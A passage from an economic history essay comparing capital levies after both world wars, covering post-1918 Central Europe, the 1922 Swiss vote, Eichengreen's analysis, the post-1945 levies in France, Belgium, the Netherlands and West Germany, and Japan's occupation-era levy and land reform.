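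The government had hoped to raise 20 billion lire from the whole programme. Kędrzyński found no evidence that it came close, though Italian statistics from the period are poor. But Loretz and Stadelmann (2021), in *Zur gesellschaftlichen Akzeptanz von einmaligen Vermögensabgaben*, cite research describing the Italian levy as a relative success, since people could afford to pay it over so many years.

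### Germany and Austria

Germany's levy, the Reichsnotopfer or "emergency sacrifice for the Reich", became law on 31 December 1919, with rates from 10 to 65 per cent. Taxpayers had thirty years to pay, or fifty if they farmed, and those in financial difficulty could postpone payment without interest almost until death. The economist Ignaz Jastrow, who had called for a levy as early as 1916, complained that only the name of his idea had survived. He asked why children and grandchildren should still be paying in 1950 or 1970 on property as it had stood in 1919.

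Germany's levy made no adjustment for rising prices, and by September 1923 a yearly payment of 10,000 marks would not have bought a loaf of bread. Officials had expected 70 to 90 billion marks and collected about 15 billion. But Kędrzyński points out that nearly 10 billion of this arrived in 1920, when it made up almost a fifth of the government's income and was far more than had been budgeted from the levy that year. Parliament also passed a law in 1920 to speed up collection. If it had demanded full payment within a year or two from the start, Germany would probably have collected much more, though many owners would have had to sell property or borrow.

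Inflation also wiped out the war debt that the levy was meant to repay. Savers who had bought war bonds lost nearly everything, while industrialists who had borrowed to buy factories repaid their loans in worthless marks. The state thus cleared its debt at the expense of a different group from the one the levy targeted. From 1923 Germany instead collected an annual wealth tax, which lasted until 1996.

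In Austria, Schumpeter left office in October 1919 without passing a levy. The Austrian Constituent National Assembly's *Stenographisches Protokoll* (1920) lists the bill for the "great capital levy" on the agenda for 21 July 1920. By March 1922, according to the Austrian National Council's *Stenographisches Protokoll* (1922), the lower house was considering the upper house's objection to a third amendment. The krone had lost most of its value by then and did not stabilise until that August. The levy raised the equivalent of about £3 million.

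O'Donovan reports that the levies caused substantial capital flight from both countries, but it is hard to establish how much of the flight was due to them. The Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Swiss Exchange and Money Rates, 1915-1923* (1924) confirms that Germans and Austrians moved considerable sums to Switzerland after the armistice, but describes fear of political upheaval as a more important reason than economic conditions. Anyone who expected the mark to collapse also had good reason to buy Swiss francs, even without a levy.

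### Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland

Czechoslovakia inherited the banknotes of the Austro-Hungarian Empire, which Austria and Hungary were still printing. Early in 1919 its finance minister, Alois Rašín, closed the borders and had officials stamp the notes inside the country. Unstamped notes were no longer money there, so people had to bring their cash to the authorities. The government also took a census of wealth, recorded all bank deposits and froze half of them, a share it later reduced to a fifth. *Modern monetary systems* reports that the law also required holders of foreign currency and foreign bills to surrender them to a state banking office.

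Parliament passed the levy on 8 April 1920, after Rašín had left office. It charged individuals between 1 and 30 per cent of their wealth and companies between 3 and 20 per cent. An additional enrichment levy took 5 to 40 per cent of individuals' wartime gains. The assessment date was 1 March 1919, more than a year earlier, and the government already had records from around that time, so it was too late for owners to escape by moving their money.

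The levy raised about £45 million. Kędrzyński also gives the figure as 45 billion koruna, about six times as much, which is probably a slip. He puts the yield at 60 per cent of the plan and 8 per cent of national income, while O'Donovan says it was about half of what officials had expected. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists discuss policy, attributes the shortfall to difficulty assessing and enforcing the tax and to an unstable economy that left many taxpayers struggling to pay. Falling prices probably made it harder for them. Rašín returned to office in 1922 and favoured a strong currency, and as the koruna rose, a debt fixed in koruna took a larger share of each taxpayer's real income.

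Hungary introduced its levy in 1921 under finance minister Lóránt Hegedüs, who resigned that September. Large landowners and small farmers both opposed it, and the government soon repealed it. The tax still raised the equivalent of £15 million, five times as much as Austria's levy.

Poland waited until August 1923 to introduce its levy and set a target of a billion Swiss francs, which protected the total from inflation. The levy was to end once the government had collected that sum. Rates were low, from 1.2 to 13 per cent, but the government collected only about 40 per cent of the target and then replaced the levy with a small permanent property tax. Kędrzyński infers from his cases that levies with very high top rates failed more badly than those with moderate ones, but he has only a handful of cases, and the German rates did not cause the mark's collapse.

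### The Swiss vote of December 1922

Switzerland stayed out of the war but borrowed to keep its army mobilised. On 13 September 1921 the Social Democrats submitted a petition for a levy to pay for old-age insurance and other social programmes. Brooks (1923), in *Swiss Initiative Vote of December 3, 1922*, counts 87,535 signatures, well above the required 50,000. The levy would have applied to wealth above 80,000 francs, at rates from 8 to 60 per cent. Brooks puts the start of the top rate at 3 million francs, but the proposal's text, as reprinted by Loretz and Stadelmann, puts it at about 30 million. Either way, most taxpayers would have paid far less than the top rate. Under the reprinted scale, a single person with 200,000 francs would have paid 11,400, or 5.7 per cent of their wealth.

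The Swiss government estimated that the levy would affect 0.6 per cent of the population. The proposed constitutional article would have lapsed once the state had collected the levy, so supporters could promise that it would happen only once. Voters nevertheless rejected the proposal by 736,952 to 109,702, or 87 per cent to 13, according to the Federal Council's *Botschaft des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung zu dem Ergebnis der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung* (1923). Every canton voted against it. Turnout was 86.3 per cent, the highest in the history of Swiss federal votes, although only men could vote.

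The Social Democrats had won about 171,000 votes in the parliamentary election five weeks earlier, so at least a third of their voters either opposed the levy or stayed at home. Loretz and Stadelmann conclude that the opponents' arguments persuaded people, above all the argument that nobody could guarantee the levy would happen only once. Their figures compare voting across 25 cantons, so they cannot show which argument mattered. Support was higher in densely populated and industrial cantons, which could have many explanations. Bolliger (2010), in *Demagogischer Abstimmungskampf mobilisiert eine Rekordzahl an Bürgern*, describes a bitter campaign in which opponents warned of communism, official snooping and the end of bank secrecy. They also said employers would pass the cost on through lower wages and higher prices. Two bishops told Catholics to vote no.

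The proposal gave owners plenty of time to move their money. The assessment date was 31 December 1922, fifteen months after the petition and four weeks after the vote. The drafters planned for the state to stamp all securities and cancel the claims of anyone holding unstamped ones, but parliament would have had to pass those rules after a yes vote.

Newspapers reported a panic. The Associated Press wrote from Geneva in November that Swiss securities had fallen by 20 to 40 per cent in three weeks and that more than $400 million had already left the country. The second figure is hard to believe, since it roughly equalled the whole Swiss federal debt. *Capital Levy Proposal* (1922), a cable in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, reported that the Swiss National Bank had issued 90 million francs in notes within a week. People seem to have hoarded cash, but the stock of notes that December was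 smaller than a year earlier.

The Federal Reserve Bulletin's account, written after the event, is more reliable. It states that the proposal caused foreign and Swiss balances to leave the country, and that the head of the finance department called a conference to limit the export of funds. It names other causes, including low Swiss interest rates, high taxes and the recovery of the Austrian currency. The Swiss franc had begun to fall in May 1922, before parliament debated the levy, and was still about 10 per cent below its gold parity with the dollar a year after the vote. The levy proposal probably sped up an outflow that had already begun.

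### Eichengreen's explanation

The most influential account of these failures is Eichengreen (1989), *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*. He begins with the time-consistency problem, the worry that a government that has taxed existing wealth once will do it again. He argues that a levy need not reduce saving if it depends on an exceptional event. If savers expect a ruinous war about once in fifty years, and expect the state to take a fifth of their wealth when it comes, the expected cost is 0.4 per cent of wealth a year. When the war comes and the state collects the levy, savers learn nothing new about how the state behaves in ordinary times, so they should save as much as before.

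Eichengreen attaches three conditions. People must have fully anticipated the possibility, outsiders must be able to verify that the event happened, and the government must not be able to cause it. A debt from careless government spending would fail the third condition, because savers would expect more careless spending and another levy. The First World War easily met the second condition but probably not the first, because few savers in 1913 had imagined such a war or such a tax.

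The second half of Eichengreen's argument is political. A levy takes a great deal from a few people, who are certain to resist it. In a democracy their objections delay the levy, which gives owners time to move their money and reduces the yield. The reason for the tax also weakens as the war recedes. His only successful case is Japan after the Second World War, where an occupying army had suspended much of normal politics. Because foreigners had imposed the levy, savers had less reason to hold it against later Japanese governments.

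The delays in the 1920s fit this account only in part.

| Country | Date of law | Months after November 1918 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | November 1919 | 12 | Far below target |
| Germany | December 1919 | 13 | About a fifth of the expected sum |
| Czechoslovakia | April 1920 | 17 | 50 to 60 per cent of the expected sum |
| Austria | July 1920 | 20 | About £3 million |
| Hungary | 1921 | 26 or more | About £15 million, then repeal |
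| Poland | August 1923 | 57 | About 40 per cent of the target |

Italy and Germany passed their capital levies faster than Czechoslovakia but had less success with them. Czechoslovakia had recorded and frozen assets a year before its parliament agreed on the rates, so it lost little during the long debate. In Germany, slow collection did more damage than slow legislation, and the losses came from inflation as well as capital flight. The Swiss proposal fits Eichengreen's sequence better, because money left during a long public debate about a tax that never passed.

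Czechoslovakia's levy also partly resembled Eichengreen's cases of levies imposed from outside, because part of the burden fell on a minority with little political power. German speakers made up nearly a quarter of the population and owned much of the country's industry. *Czechoslovak Tariffs in the 1920s* (Krpec and Hloušek, 2021) traces the country's trade policy to this ethnic division of the economy. The assembly that passed the levy, ten days before the first parliamentary election, had no German members, so some of the owners with the most to lose had no representatives who could vote to delay it.

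Eichengreen wrote *The capital levy in theory and practice* when Europe was again worried about debt. The version published in a 1990 book opens with Italy, Belgium and Ireland, whose debts were each around a year's national output. He warned that his findings were "not encouraging" for anyone who wanted to use a levy there. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (Brassac, 2026), a study of the French levy of 1945, quotes this warning beside a similar verdict British economists reached in 1941.

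After the financial crisis of 2008 some Europeans proposed levies again, and the International Monetary Fund drew on Eichengreen's survey for a short box in its *Fiscal Monitor* of October 2013. The box concluded that the main problem with past levies had been "a simple failure to achieve debt reduction", because delay allowed avoidance and capital flight, which spurred inflation. In Germany inflation probably also caused capital flight, since a falling mark gave people a reason to send money abroad. The box attracted so much attention that the following month Keen denied, in an article for the IMF, that the organisation was proposing a levy. He wrote that such taxes had "rarely raised much revenue" and repeated that Japan was the only success. O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen studied almost only the levies of the 1920s and left out those that European governments imposed after 1945, most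 of which raised considerably more.

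## Capital levies after the Second World War in Western Europe

Western European governments tried capital levies again after the Second World War. They had large debts and ruined cities, and some of the wealth that survived belonged to people who had traded with the German occupiers or sold food on the black market. Ten countries, including Belgium, France, the Netherlands and West Germany, passed levies between 1945 and 1952. In a 1959 survey of the results, the economist Peter Robson judged their success "greater than anyone would reasonably have expected" after the experience of the 1920s.

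### France's national solidarity levy

In 1944 the French Resistance promised a progressive tax on war profits, and in August 1945 Charles de Gaulle's provisional government introduced a "national solidarity levy" in two parts. The first was a capital levy on everything a person owned on 4 June 1945, with rates from 3 per cent above 200,000 francs to 20 per cent above 300 million. The average adult owned about 120,000 francs, so most people owed nothing. A single person with 10 million francs owed 594,000, or just under 6 per cent, before family deductions. The finance ministry expected only 71 people to reach the top rate.

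The second part was an enrichment levy on wealth gained since 1 January 1940. It started at 5 per cent on gains above 50,000 francs and rose to 100 per cent on gains above 5 million. A single person with taxable gains of 5 million owed about 2.8 million. The same gains also counted as wealth for the capital levy.

France had no annual wealth tax, so officials borrowed the rules of the inheritance tax, and contemporaries spoke of a "fiscal death". On 4 June the government had begun exchanging old banknotes for new ones at 35,000 counters, which revealed hoarded cash. René Pleven, the finance minister, had announced the exchange on the radio only two days earlier. Officials could also use a wartime register of listed shares and a census from that January of gold, foreign currency and assets abroad.

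Exchange controls probably did more to limit capital flight than the backdated assessment date, which O'Donovan credits, because they had restricted transfers abroad since September 1939. Pleven had already defended the tax before the Consultative Assembly in March, so the date cannot have surprised many owners.

Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, uses official statistics and surviving tax returns to reassess the levy. Taxpayers filed 2.4 million returns, equivalent to 15 per cent of households, and declared about 2,700 billion francs. That is 85 per cent of Brassac's estimate of all private wealth, although the estimate omits gold and furniture, which the returns covered. Taxpayers owed about 130 billion francs in total, or 12 per cent of national income in 1945.

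Inflation reduced the value of the levies before they were paid. Taxpayers owed the enrichment levy in two instalments and the capital levy in four, mostly in 1946 and 1947, while prices rose by about 50 per cent a year. The 49 billion francs that the treasury received in 1946 equalled 4.7 per cent of 1945 national income but only 2.1 per cent of 1946 national income, which had more than doubled in francs. Receipts fell to 1.2 per cent of national income in 1947, 0.3 per cent in 1948 and 0.1 per cent in 1949.

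Those yearly shares add up to 3.7 per cent, whereas Brassac's summary gives 3.2 per cent. The lower figure comes from dividing the total by average national income over the period, which gives too little weight to the francs collected early, when they were worth more. On either measure the state received less than a third of what it had assessed. Inflation caused most of the shrinkage, but the economic recovery also contributed, because a fixed sum becomes a smaller share of a growing income.

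Legislators responded to the problem by halving the time allowed for payment in February 1946. In June 1947 they added a surcharge of 25 per cent, which taxpayers nicknamed the "fifth quarter".

The levy met its target in francs. Jean Guérin, who wrote a thesis on it in 1949, estimated its expected yield at 90 to 100 billion after legislators doubled the tax-free threshold. The two parts brought in about 96 billion without the surcharge. Brassac therefore calls the levy "fairly successful". O'Donovan is less impressed because almost every other European levy of the period raised more relative to national income and because taxpayers resented the paperwork.

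### Who paid in Paris, and why war profiteers escaped

To find out who paid, Brassac sampled about 2,300 of the 210,000 returns filed in Paris, with extra cases from the three districts where the rich were concentrated. Among people in the top 0.01 per cent of French incomes, the median bill for the two levies together was 13 per cent of wealth, or 115 per cent of a year's income. The capital levy alone came to about 7 per cent of their wealth. Brassac concludes that the capital levy worked as an extra income tax. Contemporaries reported no wave of asset sales.

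That conclusion fits the people at the very top less well. Most of their bill was due within two years, and some must have sold shares or drawn on savings to pay it. The income figures are approximate, since Brassac projected 1946 incomes from 1944 tax data, and Paris was much richer than the rest of France. The sample does show that the levy reached people the income tax missed. In the sample, a fifth of the returns from the richest tenth of Parisians came from people who owed the levy but had reported no taxable income.

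The richest Parisians were not the ones who paid the most enrichment levy. Their names suggest that their fortunes dated from before the war. More than half of the sampled taxpayers owed no enrichment levy. Across France, people declared 293 billion francs of wartime gains and owed about 9 per cent of that, although the top rate was 100 per cent.

The way officials measured enrichment explains part of this result. They had no record of what each person had owned in 1940, so they could not calculate the gain directly. Instead, taxpayers divided their property into "old" assets, owned before the war or inherited since, and "new" assets. Someone whose old factory had tripled in price owed no enrichment levy on the increase. Taxpayers could subtract from their new assets the proceeds of wartime sales, half of the income they had declared to the tax office during the war, and an allowance for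 cash they might have held in 1940. Farmers could usually deduct up to 300,000 francs more, and nearly a quarter of the very richest Parisians in the sample claimed this deduction through their country estates.

The deduction for declared income favoured people who had paid their taxes honestly. A black marketeer could not use it for earnings he had never reported, but a rate of 80 or 100 per cent gave him a strong reason to keep hiding them. Guérin noticed that returns filed late, voluntarily or after an inspection, showed less wealth but more enrichment than those filed on time. By the middle of 1949, inspections and late returns had added about 41 billion francs to the declared gains. Nobody has estimated total wartime enrichment in France, so the share that escaped the levy is unknown.

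Finance ministry staff had warned early on that an enrichment levy would be difficult to run, but it was the popular part of the law. The Consultative Assembly broadly agreed on taxing war gains heavily but disagreed about the capital levy, which proved much easier to collect. A separate programme to confiscate illicit profits did no better than the enrichment levy. According to O'Donovan, the authorities had imposed penalties of 147 billion francs by 1950 and collected about a quarter of them.

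### Belgium and the Netherlands

Belgium set a single rate of 5 per cent for its capital levy. It also imposed two taxes on wartime income, one of 95 per cent on exceptional profits and one of 100 per cent on profits from supplying the enemy. The government expected 63 billion francs from the three taxes and received 47 billion. The capital levy supplied about two thirds of that, despite its much lower rate.

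Brassac puts the three Belgian taxes at 31 per cent of national income in 1945. Taxpayers had seven years to pay the capital levy, and prices and incomes rose in the meantime. The levy was worth 21 per cent of national income in 1945, but when each year's receipts are measured against that year's national income, they add up to only about 12 per cent.

The Dutch government had more success with wartime gains. Under a law of September 1946, it taxed increases in wealth at 50 to 70 per cent if taxpayers could prove they were legitimate and at 90 per cent if they could not. A trader who had gained 40,000 guilders owed 20,000 with proof and 36,000 without it. In July 1947 parliament added a levy on total wealth, at rates from 4 to 20 per cent.

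The two Dutch taxes raised 3.2 billion guilders against an expected 5.1 billion, and 65 per cent of the receipts came from the tax on gains. The comparable French share was about 20 per cent. Dutch receipts in 1948 alone were worth 15 per cent of national income, more than France had assessed in total. Brassac has not yet established the reason for the difference. The burden of proof is an obvious possible explanation, although it could not help officials tax gains they never discovered. The Netherlands had also taxed wealth annually since the 1890s, so inspectors could compare a new return with one from before the occupation.

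| Country | Assessment date | Date of law | Rates on wealth (per cent) | Expected yield | Collected | Sum of yearly receipts as shares of national income (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | October 1944 | October 1945 | 5 | 63 billion francs from three taxes | 47 billion francs | 12 (capital levy only) |
| France | June 1945 | August 1945 | 3 to 20 | 90 to 100 billion francs | 96 billion francs, or 130 billion with surcharge and late payments | 3.7 |
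| Netherlands | January 1947 (wealth levy) | September 1946 and July 1947 | 4 to 20 | 5.1 billion guilders | 3.2 billion guilders | 22 |
| West Germany | June 1948 | August 1952 | 50 | About 60 per cent of 1952 national income assessed | 46 billion marks | 29 |

### West Germany's equalisation of burdens

West Germany's levy was the largest, and it grew out of the currency reform of June 1948. The Allies replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark and cancelled more than nine tenths of the value of savings, while houses, factories and shares kept their value. Most debts shrank to a tenth of their amount, so a landlord with a mortgage gained what savers had lost. Bombing had already destroyed many other people's property, and about eight million Germans had arrived from the lost eastern territories and neighbouring countries, most of them with very little.

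In August 1952 the West German parliament passed the Equalisation of Burdens Act (Lastenausgleich) to share out these losses. It imposed a levy of 50 per cent on net wealth as of 21 June 1948, the day after the currency reform, with few exemptions. The rate was symbolic, suggesting that those who had kept their property would split it equally with those who had lost theirs. Two further charges recovered part of what borrowers had gained when their mortgages and business loans shrank.

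Few owners could have raised half their wealth in cash, and parliament gave them until 1979 to pay in quarterly instalments. A manufacturer with 600,000 marks in June 1948 owed 300,000, or 10,000 a year over thirty years before interest. If the firm earned 8 per cent on its 1948 value, the instalments would take about a fifth of its profit. By 1960 the profit might have trebled, while the instalments stayed the same. The law also charged interest, at higher rates on business property than on houses and at the lowest rates on farms and forests, but it fixed these rates in advance and never adjusted the debt for inflation.

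The burden therefore shrank, but much more slowly than in France. Receipts averaged 2.2 per cent of national income a year in the 1950s, 0.9 per cent in the 1960s and 0.3 per cent in the 1970s. They add up to about 29 per cent, or roughly half of the 60 per cent of national income that officials had assessed. O'Donovan quotes a yield of 71 per cent from Robson, but Robson wrote in 1959, twenty years before the last instalments, so his figure must have included payments not yet made. Even under favourable conditions, the burden of the German levy shrank greatly relative to national income, mostly because the economy grew so fast.

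The receipts went into a separate fund for people who had lost property in the war. The fund paid pensions, made loans, and helped finance social housing and new jobs. Payments for specific lost houses and businesses began only in 1957, and some claims remained open into the twenty-first century. The levy covered about two fifths of the programme's cost, and other taxes, including the annual wealth tax, covered the rest.

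The levy had defenders because its revenue was earmarked. The expellees founded their own party in 1950, and it joined the federal government in 1953, so any politician who proposed cancelling the remaining instalments would have offended a large bloc of voters. In France the revenue went into the general budget, and critics at the time complained that a tax introduced to rebuild the country had no reconstruction fund.

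### Why these levies ran better than those of the 1920s

Robson gave three reasons, which Brassac repeats: governments combined the levies with currency reforms, capital controls were in force, and inflation was generally lower than after the First World War.

The currency reforms brought cash into official hands, as the Czechoslovak stamping of banknotes had in 1919. France, Belgium and West Germany tied their dates for assessing wealth to the reforms. Belgium and the Netherlands also froze bank accounts, which kept the money within reach of the tax office. Pierre Mendès France, then a minister, had wanted to do the same in France, but de Gaulle preferred Pleven's milder plan. Freezing accounts suited the Belgian and Dutch levies, whose main purpose, according to Robson, was to fight inflation. Money paid in tax could not later push up prices.

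Capital controls closed the route to Switzerland that German and Austrian owners had used after 1918. After 1945 Europeans usually needed official permission to buy foreign currency, and the international monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944 allowed governments to keep such rules for decades. O'Donovan found no large-scale capital flight in response to either the French or the German levy.

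Lower inflation is the reason of Robson's that generalises least well, since he himself made exceptions for France and Italy. Italy's 1947 levy had a top rate above 60 per cent and roughly met its targets in lire, but it never raised more than 0.7 per cent of national income in a year. Germany had mild inflation and rapid growth after 1952, and its levy raised by far the most.

Assessing a levy as of a past date keeps owners from reducing their bills afterwards. It also lets inspectors value each estate once and then take years to settle disputes, as French inspectors did until about 1952. But to collect the money, the state still needs property within its reach and a currency that keeps its value.

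A fixed valuation date also leaves the owner with the risk that prices will fall. Someone whose shares collapse the following year still owes tax on the old price, which is why the German law offered reductions to families whose wealth later fell below a threshold. Even so, the German party Die Linke proposed a new levy in 2020 to pay for the pandemic, modelled on the Lastenausgleich and assessing wealth as of 1 January that year. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, studied how much it would raise.

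### Did democratic delay matter?

West Germany is the hardest case to reconcile with Eichengreen's view that democratic delay makes capital levies fail. Its parliament passed the levy more than four years after the assessment date, following long public bargaining between parties and interest groups, yet West Germany collected more than any other state in Western Europe. O'Donovan suggests that the delay helped, because the economy had settled and the public debate produced a compromise that voters accepted.

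The German case was not purely democratic, however. The Allied currency law of 1948 had instructed German legislators to share out the burdens by the end of that year. They missed the deadline, but in 1949 they passed an emergency aid law that made owners start paying, so the government was collecting money during much of the long debate. The 1952 act credited those payments against the final bill.

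The quicker levies partly support Eichengreen. De Gaulle's government introduced the French levy by decree, two months before the first post-war election, after consulting an unelected assembly. The Belgian parliament that passed the levy had been elected in 1939. But the Netherlands held an election in May 1946, and the new parliament passed both Dutch taxes within fourteen months. O'Donovan adds that rich opponents were weak everywhere on the continent because so many people suspected that wartime fortunes came from collaboration.

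These cases suggest that delay prevents a levy only when owners can use the time to move their wealth out of reach. German industrialists in 1950 could lobby, and some did, but they had no easy way to send a factory or its earnings abroad, whereas the Swiss in 1922 could move money by telephoning a foreign bank. Eichengreen's other mechanism, in which the reason for a levy fades as the war recedes, worked more slowly in West Germany, where millions of expellees in temporary housing reminded voters of the war every day.

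People had some reason to fear that a one-off levy would be repeated. Switzerland imposed levies in 1940 and 1945, and Finland in 1941 and 1945. French trade unions proposed a recurring tax on wealth and enrichment in 1947. Investment still boomed in much of Western Europe in the 1950s, but so many other things encouraged it that the boom is poor evidence of how the levies affected investment.

Britain chose not to impose a levy, though the economist John Maynard Keynes had favoured one early in the war. An official inquiry into the national debt, set up in 1944 at the request of the Labour leader Clement Attlee, preferred long-term borrowing at low interest. O'Donovan points out that Britain still had a working tax administration and no collaborators' fortunes to deal with. It could keep collecting a high income tax far more effectively than the French state could in 1945.

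### Effects on the distribution of wealth

The French levy left the distribution of wealth almost unchanged. Brassac calculated an upper limit on its effect by assuming that the Paris sample represented the whole country and that everyone paid at once out of wealth. Under these assumptions, the share of the richest tenth would have fallen from 70 to 67.7 per cent, and that of the richest 1 per cent by 1.3 percentage points. The true effect must have been smaller, because most people paid in instalments, largely out of income. Legislators had not intended a large change; they wanted to spread the losses of the war and said little about changing who was rich.

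*Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2022) estimates the effect of Germany's levy by comparing the actual distribution of wealth with what it would probably have been without particular events. It estimates that the levy reduced the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth by about 3 percentage points, and that wartime destruction and the dismantling of factories reduced it by another 3. The total fall during the war and its aftermath was about 10 points. A later version, *Wealth and Its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2021* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2024), ranks post-war taxation as one of the century's great equalisers, along with the collapse of share prices after the First World War and in the Great Depression.

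Part of the German fund restored property to families who had owned it before the war, so a dispossessed landowner could receive more than a labourer who had lost a rented room. The richest 1 per cent's share of wealth stayed within a narrow range after the early 1950s, although owners kept paying instalments on the levy for another quarter of a century. In 1978, a year before the last instalments fell due, the poorer half of West German households owned about 5 per cent of the country's private wealth.

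## Japan under occupation, 1945 to 1950

After the Second World War, occupied Japan taxed existing fortunes more heavily than any Western European country did, and it also redistributed farmland. American-led forces under General Douglas MacArthur governed the country through its ministries and parliament from the surrender in August 1945 until 1952. Their headquarters issued orders, and Japanese officials drafted the laws and carried them out.

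### A levy of up to 90 per cent

In November 1945 MacArthur's headquarters told the Japanese government to plan a tax of 100 per cent on war profits and a capital levy rising to at least 70 per cent. The finance ministry wanted the levy to help repay the bonds it had sold during the war. Henry Shavell, an American financial adviser, said the levy's main purpose was "to level off excessive concentrations of economic power", according to Ericson's *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families*.

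The early announcement gave owners time to react, and newspapers complained that people were emptying their bank accounts to avoid the new taxes. On 16 February 1946 the government froze deposits and made everyone exchange old banknotes for new ones. Japan's Ministry of Finance describes these steps as a measure against inflation, but they also brought hidden cash into official hands just before the assessment date. *The Capital Levy Law* set that date at midnight on 3 March 1946.

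Parliament passed the levy in November 1946, about fifteen months after the surrender. Italy and Germany acted slightly faster after the First World War, but with much poorer results. Eichengreen credits the occupation for Japan's success. The occupiers also controlled foreign exchange, so rich families had little chance of sending money abroad during the debate.

The levy applied to net wealth above 100,000 yen, at rates that began at 25 per cent and reached 90 per cent on the part above 15 million. Ericson gives the lowest rate as 10 per cent, a difference that would hardly affect a large fortune. A household with 200,000 yen owed 41,000, and one with a million owed 541,000. Officials combined each household's property before applying the rates, so a family could not reduce its bill by dividing shares among the children. People could pay in bonds, shares or land as well as cash.

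Mitsui Takanaga, who headed one of the eleven Mitsui families, declared property worth 47 million yen in February 1947 and lost 87 per cent of it to the levy. The ten largest business families together lost about 630 million yen, or 85 per cent of what they declared. Moriguchi and Saez's *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005*, a history based on tax records, estimates that the levy reached about 13 per cent of households and took a third of their property on average. The 5,000 richest households lost more than 70 per cent. Ericson's figures imply that 3 per cent of Japanese paid, which is probably consistent with that estimate, since 13 per cent of some 15 million households is about two million taxpayers, or 3 per cent of the population.

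### The families' shares

The zaibatsu were family-owned business groups that had dominated Japanese industry and finance before the war. Each had a holding company at the top that owned shares in banks, mines, shipyards and trading firms. The families owned 64 per cent of the main Mitsui holding company, 48 per cent of Mitsubishi's, 83 per cent of Sumitomo's and all of Yasuda's. The levy did not apply to companies, and Ericson thinks the tax office probably also left the families' stakes in these holding companies out of its calculations. A separate programme dealt with those stakes.

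On 8 October 1946 officials from the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, a Japanese agency that answered to the occupiers, collected 46 boxes of securities worth 1.25 billion yen from the Mitsui and Mitsubishi head offices in Tokyo and drove them to a bank under armed guard. By late 1947 the commission had taken the shares of 83 holding companies. It also required 56 members of ten families to give up the securities they held personally, worth another 1.2 billion yen. The finance ministry took about half of that as payment of the levy.

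The families also needed the commission's approval to sell property or withdraw money, and in the spring of 1947 it allowed them an average of 1,000 yen a month each for living expenses. In January 1948 a further law barred their close relatives from senior posts in the old group companies for ten years.

Ericson disputes the usual description of the seizure of the shares as confiscation. Historians have called it that because the original plan was to pay the families in bonds that they could not sell or borrow against for ten years. Noda Iwajirō, who ran the commission, argued that this would leave the families with nothing to live on and that American taxpayers would have to support them. In June 1947 the government changed the rules to allow payment in cash, and Noda wrote in his memoir that the commission made sure the families received it. By Ericson's estimate, the Mitsui families received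 nearly 1.2 billion yen for holding-company shares with a face value of about 630 million. The Yasuda family received less than the face value of its shares.

Noda also refused to let his staff search for property the families had not declared, and he would not show their lists of assets to the tax office. The 87 per cent that Mitsui Takanaga lost therefore refers only to the assets he chose to report.

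Between the end of 1945 and the end of 1950, the net assets of the 56 designated people fell by only 17 per cent in yen but by 97 per cent in real terms, which implies that prices rose nearly 28-fold. A family that had paid no levy and left its money in a bank would have lost about 96 per cent of the money's value. Inflation therefore caused most of the loss on whatever the families held in cash, but much of their wealth was in cash because their shares had been sold. Had they kept the shares, they would have owned part of the companies that grew so quickly in the 1950s.

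The families were still rich by Japanese standards. Ericson cites an estimate that their members' average taxable wealth fell from 308 to 47 times that of an ordinary person. The Mitsui figure is about 59 times if it includes the payments for holding-company shares.

The commission offered shares first to each firm's employees, who had bought 39 per cent of those sold by March 1950. It sold most of the rest through brokers and at public auctions. At least one family used the employees' priority to regain a business. Workers at a hotel and golf resort that had belonged to the Ōkura group sold their shares back to Ōkura Kishichirō to keep a scrap-iron dealer from acquiring it. Ōkura later hired Noda to run his hotels.

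### Farmland

In April 1946 nearly 29 per cent of Japanese farmers owned no land, and another 38 per cent rented part of what they farmed. Rents commonly took half the crop or more. Grad (1948), in *Land Reform in Japan*, estimated the rents of 1937 at 720 million yen, or 18 per cent of the value of that year's farm output. Williamson (1951), in an article of the same title, writes that farmers who could not win reform in the 1930s turned to the military, which promised them new land through conquest. The occupiers regarded tenancy as one of the causes of the war.

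On 9 December 1945 MacArthur ordered the Japanese government to produce a plan for ending tenants' dependence on landlords. Parliament passed its first land reform law later that month. It would have let resident landlords keep five hectares of rented land each. Landlords with holdings of that size or larger owned only about half of the tenanted land, so the law would have left much of it with landlords. MacArthur's headquarters judged the law inadequate, and parliament passed a much stronger one on 21 October 1946.

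Under the October law, the government bought all the land that absentee landlords rented out. Landlords who lived in the village could keep one hectare of rented land, or more on the northern island of Hokkaido. The government also bought any land beyond about three hectares that owners farmed themselves. Japan's agriculture ministry, in *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, puts these purchases at 1.74 million hectares. Because the law did not cover forests, Sumitomo Kichizaemon, the head of the Sumitomo family, kept his woodland, and largely because of it he was still among Japan's largest taxpayers around 1970.

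In December 1946, farmers elected a land commission in each village, town and city. Tenants held five seats, landlords three and farmers who owned their land two, and local governments appointed a few more members. The commissions decided which fields the state should buy, granted exemptions and settled disputes. Landlords had influence in many villages, and some took back fields from their tenants, legally or illegally, before the commissions could act. Even so, tenants had a direct interest in enforcing the law, and their seats gave them a part in carrying it out in every village.

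The maximum price for paddy, the flooded fields used to grow rice, was 40 times its official 1945 rental value, and for dry fields it was 48 times. The average price of paddy was about 760 yen per tenth of a hectare, and landlords received about 220 yen more per tenth on roughly the first three hectares (Kitamura 2022, *Tillers of Prosperity*). A resident landlord who rented out five hectares of paddy had to sell four and received about 37,000 yen, while an industrial worker earned about 100,000 yen in 1950. Tenants paid the price without the extra compensation, either at once or over decades at 3.2 per cent interest, and most finished paying within a year or two.

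Officials had calculated the land prices in the autumn of 1945 from the price of rice at the time, and they never raised them. Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform* gives the government's rice prices for later years, so the price of the land can be compared with the value of its harvest. A tenth of a hectare of average paddy produced about 300 kilograms of rice a year.

| Date | Price of 150 kg of rice (yen) | Value of one year's crop (yen) | Land price of 760 yen as a share of the crop |
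|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1945 | 150 | 300 | 253 per cent |
| 1949 | 4,600 | 9,200 | 8 per cent |
| 1950 | 6,200 | 12,400 | 6 per cent |

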